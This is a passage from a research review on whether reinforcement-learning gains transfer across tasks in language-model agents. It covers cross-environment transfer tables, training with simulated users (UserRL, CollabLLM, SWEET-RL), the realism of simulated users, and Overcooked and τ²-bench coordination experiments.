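The coding experiment tests transfer between more similar tasks than the office experiment does, since its training and test tasks are both programming. Transfer between similar tasks is common even in small models. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on text adventures, simulated household chores and software repairs. After training on text adventures with eight rooms and three objects, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 51% of harder ones with eight rooms and 12 objects, up from 3% before training. A model trained directly on the harder ones also solved 51%.

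Training on a variety of chores also helped. A model trained only on picking up and placing objects reached 63% on that chore, while one trained on the same amount of data from four other chores reached 82% on it. Because the amount of data was the same, this comparison is better than most, and it is direct evidence that the tasks share a skill. But more variety was not always better, since a model trained on a mixture of all six chores scored 76%.

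Surge AI's office experiment also hints that varied training tasks are useful. A second and third pass over the same 363 tasks made the model worse, and Mehta and colleagues suspect it was overfitting to them.

Prior training in a different domain could do harm. Wang and Ammanabrolu taught a model to do household chores by imitation, then trained it with reinforcement learning on text adventures. Its performance quickly collapsed, and the same happened when they swapped the two domains. Both are text environments where the model moves around rooms and handles objects, so they look much more alike than office work and software do.

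### Where transfer was weak or negative

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a separate copy of a model in each of five environments and tested every copy in all five. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a simple grid world). For a model with 7 billion parameters, scores changed by the following numbers of points:

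| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in other environments. Fifteen of the 20 changes in other environments were positive, so a little of the ability carried over. Transfer was larger within a single environment, where training on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points.

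Practice with a search engine produced the largest gain elsewhere, in shopping, by improving how the model searched. The original model tended to paste its entire instruction into the shop's search bar. After the practice, it searched for the key details and was better at picking the right item from the results. Question answering uses the same skill, which suggests that transfer depends on the particular skills two tasks have in common.

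The largest loss is harder to explain. Xi and colleagues attribute it to the model learning to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at each step. But when they gave a 3-billion-parameter model the same training, its shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The effect reversed between two models of the same family, so neither result is strong evidence of how this training affects shopping performance.

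Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses more consistently. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time, running each experiment with three different random seeds. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the average score fell in an environment the model had not been trained in. For instance, training on household chores cut one version's success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. That version had briefly practiced shopping beforehand, so part of the loss came from forgetting what it had just learned.

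Training on reasoning problems, without any agents, shows a similar pattern. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, though individual results elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24. Because the 18 models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on coding, and one on subjects such as law and medicine. No copy improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. Mathematics training did help with coding, but neither mathematics nor coding training helped with law, medicine or finance. A small Llama model was an exception, with a significant gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics after mathematics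 training.

*CARE-RL* (2026) adds ordinary conversation to the comparison. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained separately on mathematics, chat and instruction following. Each kind of training raised the model's score in that area by 7 to 10 points and changed its average score in the other two by a point or less. Mathematics training barely changed the chat score, which went from 37.9 to 37.0.

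Combining domains doesn't fully solve the problem. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a model trained on four domains together did worse than copies trained on each domain alone, most clearly in mathematics, chat and instruction following. Mixing can still be worthwhile because one model then handles all the domains. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained in all five of their environments, together or one after another, did well across the set. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, cites the risk of forgetting as a reason to mix agent tasks with reasoning, coding and general tasks throughout training.

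### Rich observations and long attempts

Liu and colleagues also asked why some environments did less damage than others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, preserved other abilities better than training on realistic household chores, so realism did not explain the difference. The amount of text the model had to read at each step and the length of its attempts fitted the ranking better. The two environments that did the least damage, Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory, averaged about 3,000 characters per step and 44 steps per attempt. The household chores averaged about 1,600 characters and 42 steps, and shopping averaged 3,100 characters and 34 steps.

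With only four environments, many other features could fit the ranking equally well. The length measure also partly reflects failure, because a failed attempt counted as the maximum of 50 steps.

They tested the first feature directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a nearby monitor, to what the model read in half of its attempts, without changing the task. Based on the reported success rates, combined scores in the other environments were 6% to 33% higher than after training without the extra text. This is good evidence that richer observations help, presumably because the model has to learn to pick out what matters. But the additions mostly reduced losses, since in 14 of 15 comparisons the model still scored lower than it had before any of this training. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for long attempts.

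Reasoning before each action made a larger difference. A model trained on household chores without reasoning did them almost as well as one that reasoned, but it succeeded at shopping only 1.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the model that reasoned. Models with similarly high scores in training can therefore differ widely in how well their abilities transfer to other tasks.

### How far these results support a general skill

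Surge AI's office tasks had both features that Liu and colleagues identified, which may be why training on them transferred so well. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that the model learned from tasks that branch into many subtasks, scatter evidence across files, impose conflicting requirements and make later steps depend on earlier ones. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't vary any of these features. Testing it would require a second set of office tasks with the same tools and subjects but a simpler structure.

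Neither of Surge AI's experiments had a matched control of this kind, and the company ran each only once. The experiments therefore don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, or whether the same effort spent on software tasks would have improved the office-trained model's programming more. The company also benefits commercially from evidence that expert-built environments produce broad gains. The papers disclose most of these limits, but a replication by someone who doesn't sell environments would be valuable.

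The studies with better controls tend to find less transfer, but they also train much smaller models on much narrower tasks. Their models usually have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 122 billion and a trillion in the other studies. A large model may already have the knowledge a software job needs and only have to learn to apply it consistently, so training on any long task could help, whereas a small model may have to learn each environment's rules from scratch. Hu and colleagues found that larger models did not transfer better, but their largest had 32 billion parameters. Because model size, task variety and task quality all differ between the two groups of studies, the cause of the disagreement is still unclear.

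### What remains open about assistance

Surge AI's office and software tasks differ in subject and tools, but both kinds are autonomous, so transfer between them doesn't show that the same working methods carry over to working with a person.

Some of these methods should also help when a model works with a user. A user who mentions a requirement early in a conversation benefits if the model still respects it an hour later, and anyone benefits from a model that checks its work. At least some of the training very likely carries over to assistive work, which weakens any strong version of the separate-skills view.

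But none of the behaviours in either experiment involves noticing that the instructions leave something out. In the coding tasks, the specification listed every requirement, so careful reading was enough. When the model had no way to check its result, the best it could do was build its own test, but self-checking can't supply facts that only a user knows.

The law and medicine results are indirect evidence on this. Hu and colleagues describe such questions as requiring interpretation and an ability to deal with ambiguous or incomplete information, and training on mathematics and code did not improve performance on them. But answering an exam question about an ambiguous case does not involve working with another person. The office-trained model's gain in customer service is more relevant, although it could come from better use of the tools alone, without any improvement in dealing with the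 customer.

A more informative test would compare Surge AI's models before and after training in the two conditions Sun and colleagues used, full reports and vague reports with a simulated user. If success rose equally in both, the new working methods would extend to jobs that need a person's input. If it rose by six points with full reports and stayed flat with vague ones, the model would have improved at carrying out instructions but not at finding out what a vague report leaves out.

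## Training experiments with simulated users

The model had nobody to consult in Surge AI's tasks, but other researchers have trained models with simulated users. These models nearly always get better at the interactive tasks they practise. Whether they also get better with real people seems to depend on how realistic the simulated user is. It is often hard to tell whether a model has learned a new skill or just asks more questions.

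### Building an interactive environment

Most interactive environments start with a goal that the model cannot see. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments, and one of them, IntentionGym, follows the usual steps. The designer starts with a vague request and lists the details it leaves out, marking each as high, medium or low in importance. For a request to organise a birthday dinner, the number of guests might be high and the colour of the napkins low. The model receives the request without the list.

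When the model asks a question, the environment calls a language model twice. One call writes the user's reply. It doesn't have the list of details either, so it can't reveal what the model should have asked about. The other call has the list and decides which details the question covered. The question scores 1 for each detail of high importance, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low, minus 0.2 for each detail after the first. The conversation ends when no details are left or after 16 turns.

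The reward can cover the conversation, the result or both. IntentionGym scores only the questions, and the model never does the task it has asked about. TravelGym, from the same suite, scores both. Asking about a preference earns 0.2, a successful search earns 0.2, and the final booking earns 1 for the best option or 0.8 for an acceptable one. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores only the result. In its programming tasks, the model gets a short description of a Python function, and the simulated user has the finished code. The user answers questions in plain words and never writes code. After at most 10 exchanges, the model submits its function, which earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

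In their web-design tasks, the model submits a page each round, and the simulated user compares it with a finished page and describes the differences. In both kinds of task, the finished work keeps the simulated user's replies consistent and gives a program something to grade against. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real people often have only a general idea of what they want. These environments leave out the part of a collaboration in which people work that out.

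An environment can also include a user without training the model to help that user. PersuadeGym, another of the eight, rewards the model for moving a simulated user from strong agreement with a claim to strong disagreement, whatever the claim is. In FunctionGym, the "user" is a program that applies a hidden rule to numbers, and in SearchGym the model has no way to talk to the user. A model's average score across the suite is therefore only a loose measure of how well it helps people.

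### Giving credit for a good question

A good question helps later, when the model uses the answer. Qian and colleagues found that training collapsed if each turn received only its own immediate reward, because a question in a guessing game can rule out most of the options and still receive no reward. Ordinary GRPO has the opposite problem, because it also rewards pointless turns in a successful conversation.

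The best results came from giving all turns equal credit but discounting late rewards. The score for a conversation is the sum of 0.8^(j−1) · r_j, where r_j is the reward at turn j. A correct answer counts for 0.64 at turn 3 and about 0.21 at turn 8, so a question is worthwhile only if it leads to the answer soon enough. The discount raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.57, compared with 0.51 when the rewards were just added up.

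In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) estimated what each response would lead to. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user did not ask for. The trained model first asks about choices like these. A judge that scores only the immediate response rates the code higher because it looks more complete. A correctness test gives both responses 0, because the code is wrong and the trained model's question contains no code.

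Their reward therefore comes from simulating the next few exchanges. For each response, they average the following quantity over simulated continuations of the conversation:

R = (quality of the result) + (a judge's score for interactivity) − min(λ · length, 1),

where length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Looking two exchanges ahead was enough for the question to score much higher than the code. Microsoft Research's *CollabLLM*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the simulation includes some randomness, so that the model practises on varied conversations.

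Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B on editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They report an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance over the best untrained version, which had instructions to ask clarifying questions, but the absolute gains are small. For one version of the trained model, similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the pass rate for code from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. The mathematics set had only 200 problems, so the last gain is at most eight. Interactivity, as rated by a language model, rose much more (from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents), but the training had rewarded it directly.

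Zhou and colleagues used a critic, a second model that scores each response during training. The critic has the finished code, which the model doing the task never receives, so it can tell whether a question concerns something that matters. To train the critic, they took pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. The critic gives each turn t a score A_t, and training adjusts these scores to maximise

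σ(β · ΣA_t in the better conversation − β · ΣA_t in the worse one),

where σ turns any number into a probability and β is a constant. A_t measures how much more probable the response has become under the critic than under the original model, averaged over the response's words. The averaging matters, because without it the trained model gave shorter and shorter responses and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

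Once the critic is trained, the model can learn from recorded conversations alone. At each turn, the model proposes 16 responses, the critic ranks them, and training makes a response from the top half more likely relative to one from the bottom half. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the programming tasks rose from 22.4% to 40.4%, matching GPT-4o's. Training on the same pairs of conversations without a critic raised it to 34.4%. Using a critic that couldn't see the finished code raised it to only 31.2%, so the method's advantage depends on giving the critic this hidden information. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 35.0% to 45.6%. All these tests used a simulated user in place of a person.

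*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for asking good questions. One part of the reward depends on whether the model correctly puts its private reasoning and its question inside separate markers. The other is a language model's rating of whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation and moves the task forward. Although completing the task is not rewarded, the success rate on a set of simulated booking conversations, with a limit of 20 turns, rose from 25.6% for the base model to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations did not get longer.

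The base model may already have been able to make most of these bookings and lacked only the information. But the training conversations were variations on ones from the same benchmark, so some of the gain could also come from familiarity with its restaurants, trains and hotels.

### New tasks and real people

Qian and colleagues trained models on five of their environments and kept three for testing. They first had the models imitate about 1,000 of GPT-4o's best conversations, because reinforcement learning stalled early without this step. The table gives average scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before any training and after both stages.

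| Environment | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Find out preferences and book a trip | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| FunctionGym | Work out a rule for numbers | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| TauGym | Serve a customer, using tools | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| PersuadeGym | Change the user's opinion | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| IntentionGym (not in training) | Find the details missing from a request | 1.74 | 1.81 |
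| TelepathyGym (not in training) | Guess what the user is thinking of | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| SearchGym (not in training) | Answer questions with a search engine | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(IntentionGym scores can exceed 1 because one conversation can cover several details.)

The large gains are all in environments that the model trained in. The gain in TelepathyGym was five more correct guesses out of 41. In IntentionGym, the closest test of whether a model can find what a vague request leaves out, the model was already ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the training, which added little. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 0.53 to 0.44 on the overall average, but that average obscures the pattern because nearly half of the test tasks are about travel. Xi and colleagues found much the same pattern for autonomous environments.

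People also replaced the simulated user in two of the guessing games. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models both guessed correctly in 78% of the TelepathyGym games with people, compared with 61% and 56% with the simulated user. The simulated user could say only "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. The trained models could use these hints, which is encouraging, but the untrained models were not tested with people and might have used them too.

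Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with an assistant. The assistant was the untrained Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the untrained one, and they finished 10.4% sooner. They took longest with the version that had instructions, and one user complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". The trial is direct evidence about team performance, although participants rated their own documents.

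### Simulated users are too cooperative

Real people are usually harder to work with than the models that imitate them. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared how often one agent, GPT-5.5, completed customer-service tasks with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82–84% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. Developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, and the models stay that way when they play a customer, while real customers can be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative. Simulated users can also be harder to work with than real people. When small Qwen models without special training played the user, the agent's success rate was 15–16 points lower than with real people.

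In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues tested whether this affects training. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and changed only the simulated user. For one copy, the simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a user. For another, it was the same model after it had learned to predict what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. In both cases, conversations lasted at most five exchanges, and language models scored each one to provide the reward.

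They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks. Each person saw responses from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. People chose the copy trained with the role-playing user over the original model 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the copy trained with the WildChat-based user over the original 58.1% of the time and over the other copy 57.3% of the time.

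The training scores did not show this. With the role-playing user, the two copies scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the WildChat-based user, the copy trained by role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The difference would not appear in a study that tests a model with the same simulated user that trained it. Qian and colleagues, for example, got higher scores when GPT-4o played the user in training than when Qwen3-32B did, but GPT-4o also played the user in the test.

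Improving the role-playing helped to some extent. On a benchmark made from real conversations, the copy trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the original model 55.4% of the time. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving the role-player varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. The copy trained with the WildChat-based user won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-playing user made no significant difference, but using a larger one for the WildChat-based user raised the win rate to 75.0%. A more capable model seems to write more fluently but no more like a real user, unless it has learned from what users actually wrote.

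Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing user and still found a benefit with real people on the same kinds of writing task, which is puzzling. Part of their reward compared the finished document with a target, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges. A firmer measure of the result might make up for an unrealistic user. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models, and one asked people for ratings while the other asked them to choose.

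Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to simulate users realistically. The model first learned to predict users' messages, then learned from conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. Finally, the researchers trained it to produce 13 awkward behaviours, such as withholding its criteria, changing the requirements bit by bit and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The reward in this stage depended on whether the behaviour appeared at a sensible moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the case.

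They used this simulator to train an agent in the kind of environments Qian and colleagues built, and compared it with an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with the realistic simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. An added coaching step raised the average to 31.1. In this step, a coaching model receives the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and writes a note on how the agent's response could have been better. The training update then gives more weight to the words that the agent would have assigned a higher probability if it had been given the note. The improvement is consistent but modest, and since all nine test users were language models, a trial like the one with 283 people would still be useful.

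### Practice with users who say too little

Realistic users are also more difficult, so difficulty alone might explain why they are better for training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of difficulty separately in *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026). They left the simulated user unchanged but hid each sentence of its replies from the agent with a probability of 20% or 40%, replacing it with an "inaudible" marker. The simulated user isn't told what the agent missed. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained with ordinary GRPO.

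| Replies during training | Shop tasks, full replies | Shop tasks, 40% hidden | Booking tasks, full replies | Booking tasks, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with simulated users who gave incomplete replies did not improve the model's performance with such users any more than training with users who gave full replies. On the shop tasks, it also made the model worse at dealing with users who gave full replies. Mixing the two kinds of user, or hiding more of the replies as training went on, gave no gain larger than the variation between runs. A 2-billion-parameter model did better after training with incomplete replies in a few comparisons, but these differences were also within that variation.

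A plausible reason is that hiding information makes the reward less informative. An attempt can fail because the environment hid the customer's travel date, and GRPO then discourages even the sensible parts of that attempt. Bao and colleagues address this with a method called STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The update then compares turns taken in the same situation across different attempts, which removes much of the effect of luck.

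With 40% of sentences hidden, this method brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 81.5% on the booking tasks, 6.7 points above ordinary GRPO. The same method with full replies reached 80.8%. So in this setting, assigning credit well mattered far more than practising with difficult users, although each result comes from a single run. The right way to assign credit also seems to vary between environments. The discounted scoring from *UserRL* did slightly worse here than ordinary GRPO from the same starting point (57.9% compared with 62.5% for the smaller model).

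These results count against the idea that making users harder to deal with is enough to improve training, but they don't contradict the benefits of realistic users. A simulator trained on real messages differs in what it asks for, how it phrases things and how it reacts to mistakes, whereas deleting sentences at random only removes information. Real people also don't mark where they have left something out.

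### New skill or a changed habit

A model can score higher with a simulated user because it has learned a new skill or just because it has picked up a habit of asking questions. *SpeakRL* can't distinguish these cases because it rewards the model simply for asking a question.

The programming tasks in *SWEET-RL* are more informative. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 22.4% of the time when it could ask a user questions and only 6.9% when it had to write the function immediately, so it was already using the conversation. A new willingness to ask is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise to 40.4% after training. The model might also have become better at writing this kind of function. Testing it with complete descriptions before and after training would separate improvement in writing from improvement in asking, but *SWEET-RL* reports scores without conversation only for untrained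 models.

Wu and colleagues found that their trained model did better than the same model with instructions to ask, so training taught it more than the instructions could produce. They also tested the copy trained on coding, without further training, on a set of questions that included some ambiguous ones. The untrained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and 9.6% of the clear ones, while the trained model asked on 52.8% and 27.7%. Much of the increase is plainly habit, because the clear questions needed no clarification.

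Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can separate the two effects. It assumes that the model forms some internal estimate of how ambiguous a question is and asks when the estimate passes a threshold. The distance between the two kinds of question on this scale is

d′ = z(share asked when ambiguous) − z(share asked when clear),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If training only lowered the threshold, the model would ask more about both kinds and d′ would stay the same. On these figures, it rises from about 0.32 to 0.66, so the model seems to have become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones as well as readier to ask. GPT-4o, which asked on 15.4% and 4.4%, has a d′ of about 0.69. It distinguishes the two kinds about as well as the trained model and simply asks much less. The calculation depends on the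 assumed form of the scale, though, and the test did not include the model with instructions to ask, which would have been the most useful comparison.

Bao and colleagues separated the effects of asking and training most clearly, because they changed the agent's habit of asking on its own. On the booking tasks, they told the agent that replies might be incomplete. It then asked five times as often after a reply with hidden text, but its success rate rose by only 1.9 points without training and fell by only 1.2 points with it. Reinforcement learning raised success by 16.8 points.

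They also restarted 150 conversations from points where the hidden text seemed to contain something the task needed. Restoring the full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat, made at the right moment, recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking whenever any text was hidden recovered only 12%. The agent was poor at working out which detail was still missing, and it listed as missing about half of the details it had already received. These models were limited by a lack of skill, which asking more questions did not fix.

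GPT-5-mini, by contrast, improved greatly in King and Flanigan's tests when its instructions encouraged it to ask questions. It is much stronger than the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models that Bao and colleagues trained, so the separate-skills view could be right for weak models and the habits view for strong ones.

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A simulator keeps notes on a user's beliefs, goals and mood, and an assistant called the Oracle reads the notes before it replies. Other models then learn to give the Oracle's replies without the notes. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained 27 to 41 points on a test of writing responses that respect a user's preferences. A habit of asking questions can't affect scores on this test.

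The Qwen and Llama models improved by up to 13 points on tests about what a character in a story believes or will do next, where the model has nobody to ask. The third model, OLMo, improved on one such test and got worse on another. So learning from simulated users can improve how some models reason about people. But the training data included multiple-choice questions about the simulated users, so practice with that format may account for part of the gain. The Oracle also never needs to ask anything, so a model that imitates it might learn to assume things it ought to check.

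Some of what models learn from simulated users is how to present an answer, rather than a skill or a habit of asking questions. Training with the WildChat-based user made responses more specific and clearer but had no significant effect on the correctness of code or numbers. Suh and colleagues found that its largest advantages over role-play were in creative writing, role playing and editing. One participant preferred the trained model for its clear sections and bold headings. People may like working with such a model more without getting more done.

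Even with these qualifications, the experiments establish that training can improve interactive skill, at least in small models. They don't show that a simulated user is necessary, because none of them gave a matched copy of the model the same amount of practice on autonomous tasks. They also provide little evidence about how the training affects solo performance.

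## Experiments that train on one kind of task and test on the other

A more direct way to find out whether competence is general is to train a model on work it does alone and test it with a user, or the reverse. Researchers ran such experiments with game-playing agents before they ran them with language models, and the game experiments still have some of the best controls.

### Partners in a kitchen

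In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each serving. They can't send messages, so each has to work out what the other is about to do.

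Many of the best game-playing systems of the time had learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games partly because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. When the players share a score, a partner's mistake hurts both of them, especially if the agent was relying on perfect play. In their example, an agent chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner replied correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and the agent ends up with 1.

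Some agents trained with copies of themselves, some with a population of other learning agents, and some with a model of a human player. To make the human model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a small network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next action. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for a person in the tests.

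The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in, and agents trained directly with the stand-in did better still. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. Teams that included the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher on average. They scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

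The advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' quirks. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one.

Another possible explanation is that practice with their human model, which played somewhat erratically, prepared the agent for unexpected situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but a later experiment gives it some support. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They saved each one before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to play well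 with all 96 saved partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. Agents with different starting weights learn different conventions, such as which way to step aside, and the early versions provide unskilled partners.

In their trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents of every type. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent served more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model, and people also liked that agent best. Leaving the early, unskilled versions of its partners out of training cut the average number of soups served with a stand-in for a human player from 10.6 to 4.7, and with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0.

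So an agent can learn to work with people without human data, provided it practises with partners who behave in many different ways. Suh and colleagues found that a simulated user had to learn from real messages to be useful, but a user can type anything, whereas an Overcooked player has only six possible actions, so a varied set of artificial partners can cover much of what people do. The human-model agents were also a fairly weak comparison. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares such models with real players in three of these kitchens and finds that the models don't cover the full range of human play, for instance in how partners divide up the deliveries.

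These experiments show that an agent can score highly with copies of itself and still be a seriously flawed partner for people. This weakness is probably less severe in language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, while the self-play agents had no information about people. The games also leave out a large part of assistance, because all players share the goal of making soup and the agent never has to find out what its partner wants.

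### Chess with a weaker partner

Chess allows a comparison with purely solo skill, which Overcooked does not, because self-play in Overcooked is still a kind of teamwork. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes agents built for collaborative variants of chess, in which a strong engine shares a side with a much weaker one. With weak partners, these agents outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess player, even though they were worse at ordinary chess. The leading engine looks for near-optimal moves without allowing for a partner who may follow them up badly.

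This is a clear example of what the separate-skills view predicts, since the better player was the worse partner. It shows that a system can be better at playing and worse at partnering, but not that this is usual. The partners were engines rather than people, and a conventional engine cannot use the information that its partner is a beginner, whereas a language model can be told this in a sentence. If that were enough to make the model play differently, the difference between playing well and partnering well would be one of habit rather than skill.

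### From tool use to customer service

The usual test of this kind for language models is τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One language model plays the customer, and the model being tested has to look up records, apply the company's policy and reply.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to compare two sets of autonomous training tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,417 tasks that a model generated in 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and a program to check the answer. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and further rules apply to cheaper hotels. The request lists every condition at the start.

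Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's scores on τ²-bench and two other tool-use benchmarks. Training only on coding and web search did not improve them. Neither set of tasks includes a user who holds back information, so such a user can't explain the difference. The choice of autonomous tasks can evidently have a large effect on scores in an interactive test. But the model trained on coding and search was a separate version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the two may have differed in other ways, including the amount of training.

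DeepSeek also had the tested model play the customer. The finished DeepSeek-V3.2, which had many other kinds of training, scored 80.3% in this setup. That figure may be too high, because in Overcooked, an agent's scores with a copy of itself poorly predicted its scores with people.

Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated the support department of an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The paper mentions simulated customers, but in the training procedure it describes, the model receives a prompt, makes tool calls and gives a final response. The reward is the share of expert-written criteria that the response meets. In one task, the model had to find orders that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket. The original model compared dates inconsistently, while the trained model compared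 them explicitly and excluded orders from before the ticket.

After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 improved on all of these tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same simulated shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail customers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long autonomous jobs | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain with simulated customers was about as large as the gain on autonomous jobs, as the general-skill view predicts. However, the retail test also involves orders, returns and shop policies, so the model may only have become better at handling these. Mehta and colleagues' examples of improved behaviour all come from the training environment, and in none of them did the model have to draw information out of a customer.

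Similar subject matter is probably not the whole explanation. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models trained on generated tasks spanning several software environments improved on outside benchmarks, including τ²-bench. They improved even on the test tasks that least resembled the training tasks, and greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains. Surge AI's office-trained model also improved on τ²-bench.

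A more basic limitation is that a retail customer mainly states a request and supplies facts, such as which order is wrong. Someone writing a report with a model also changes their mind, judges drafts and knows things they haven't thought to mention. A model can therefore score higher on customer service without getting better at handling these parts of collaboration. Repeating the test with all of the customer's facts in the opening message would show how much of a gain depends on the conversation.

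### From one long request to a long conversation

In another Surge AI study, training without any conversations produced large gains in a model's conversational performance. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 single requests, such as drawing up a schedule or writing a business document. Each request had 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward was the share that the response met.

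They then tested the model on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Its overall score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. On the part that tests whether a model still follows an instruction from an earlier turn, the score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. They suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether the requirements come in one message or accumulate over a conversation. They did not test this explanation, and they trained the model only once.

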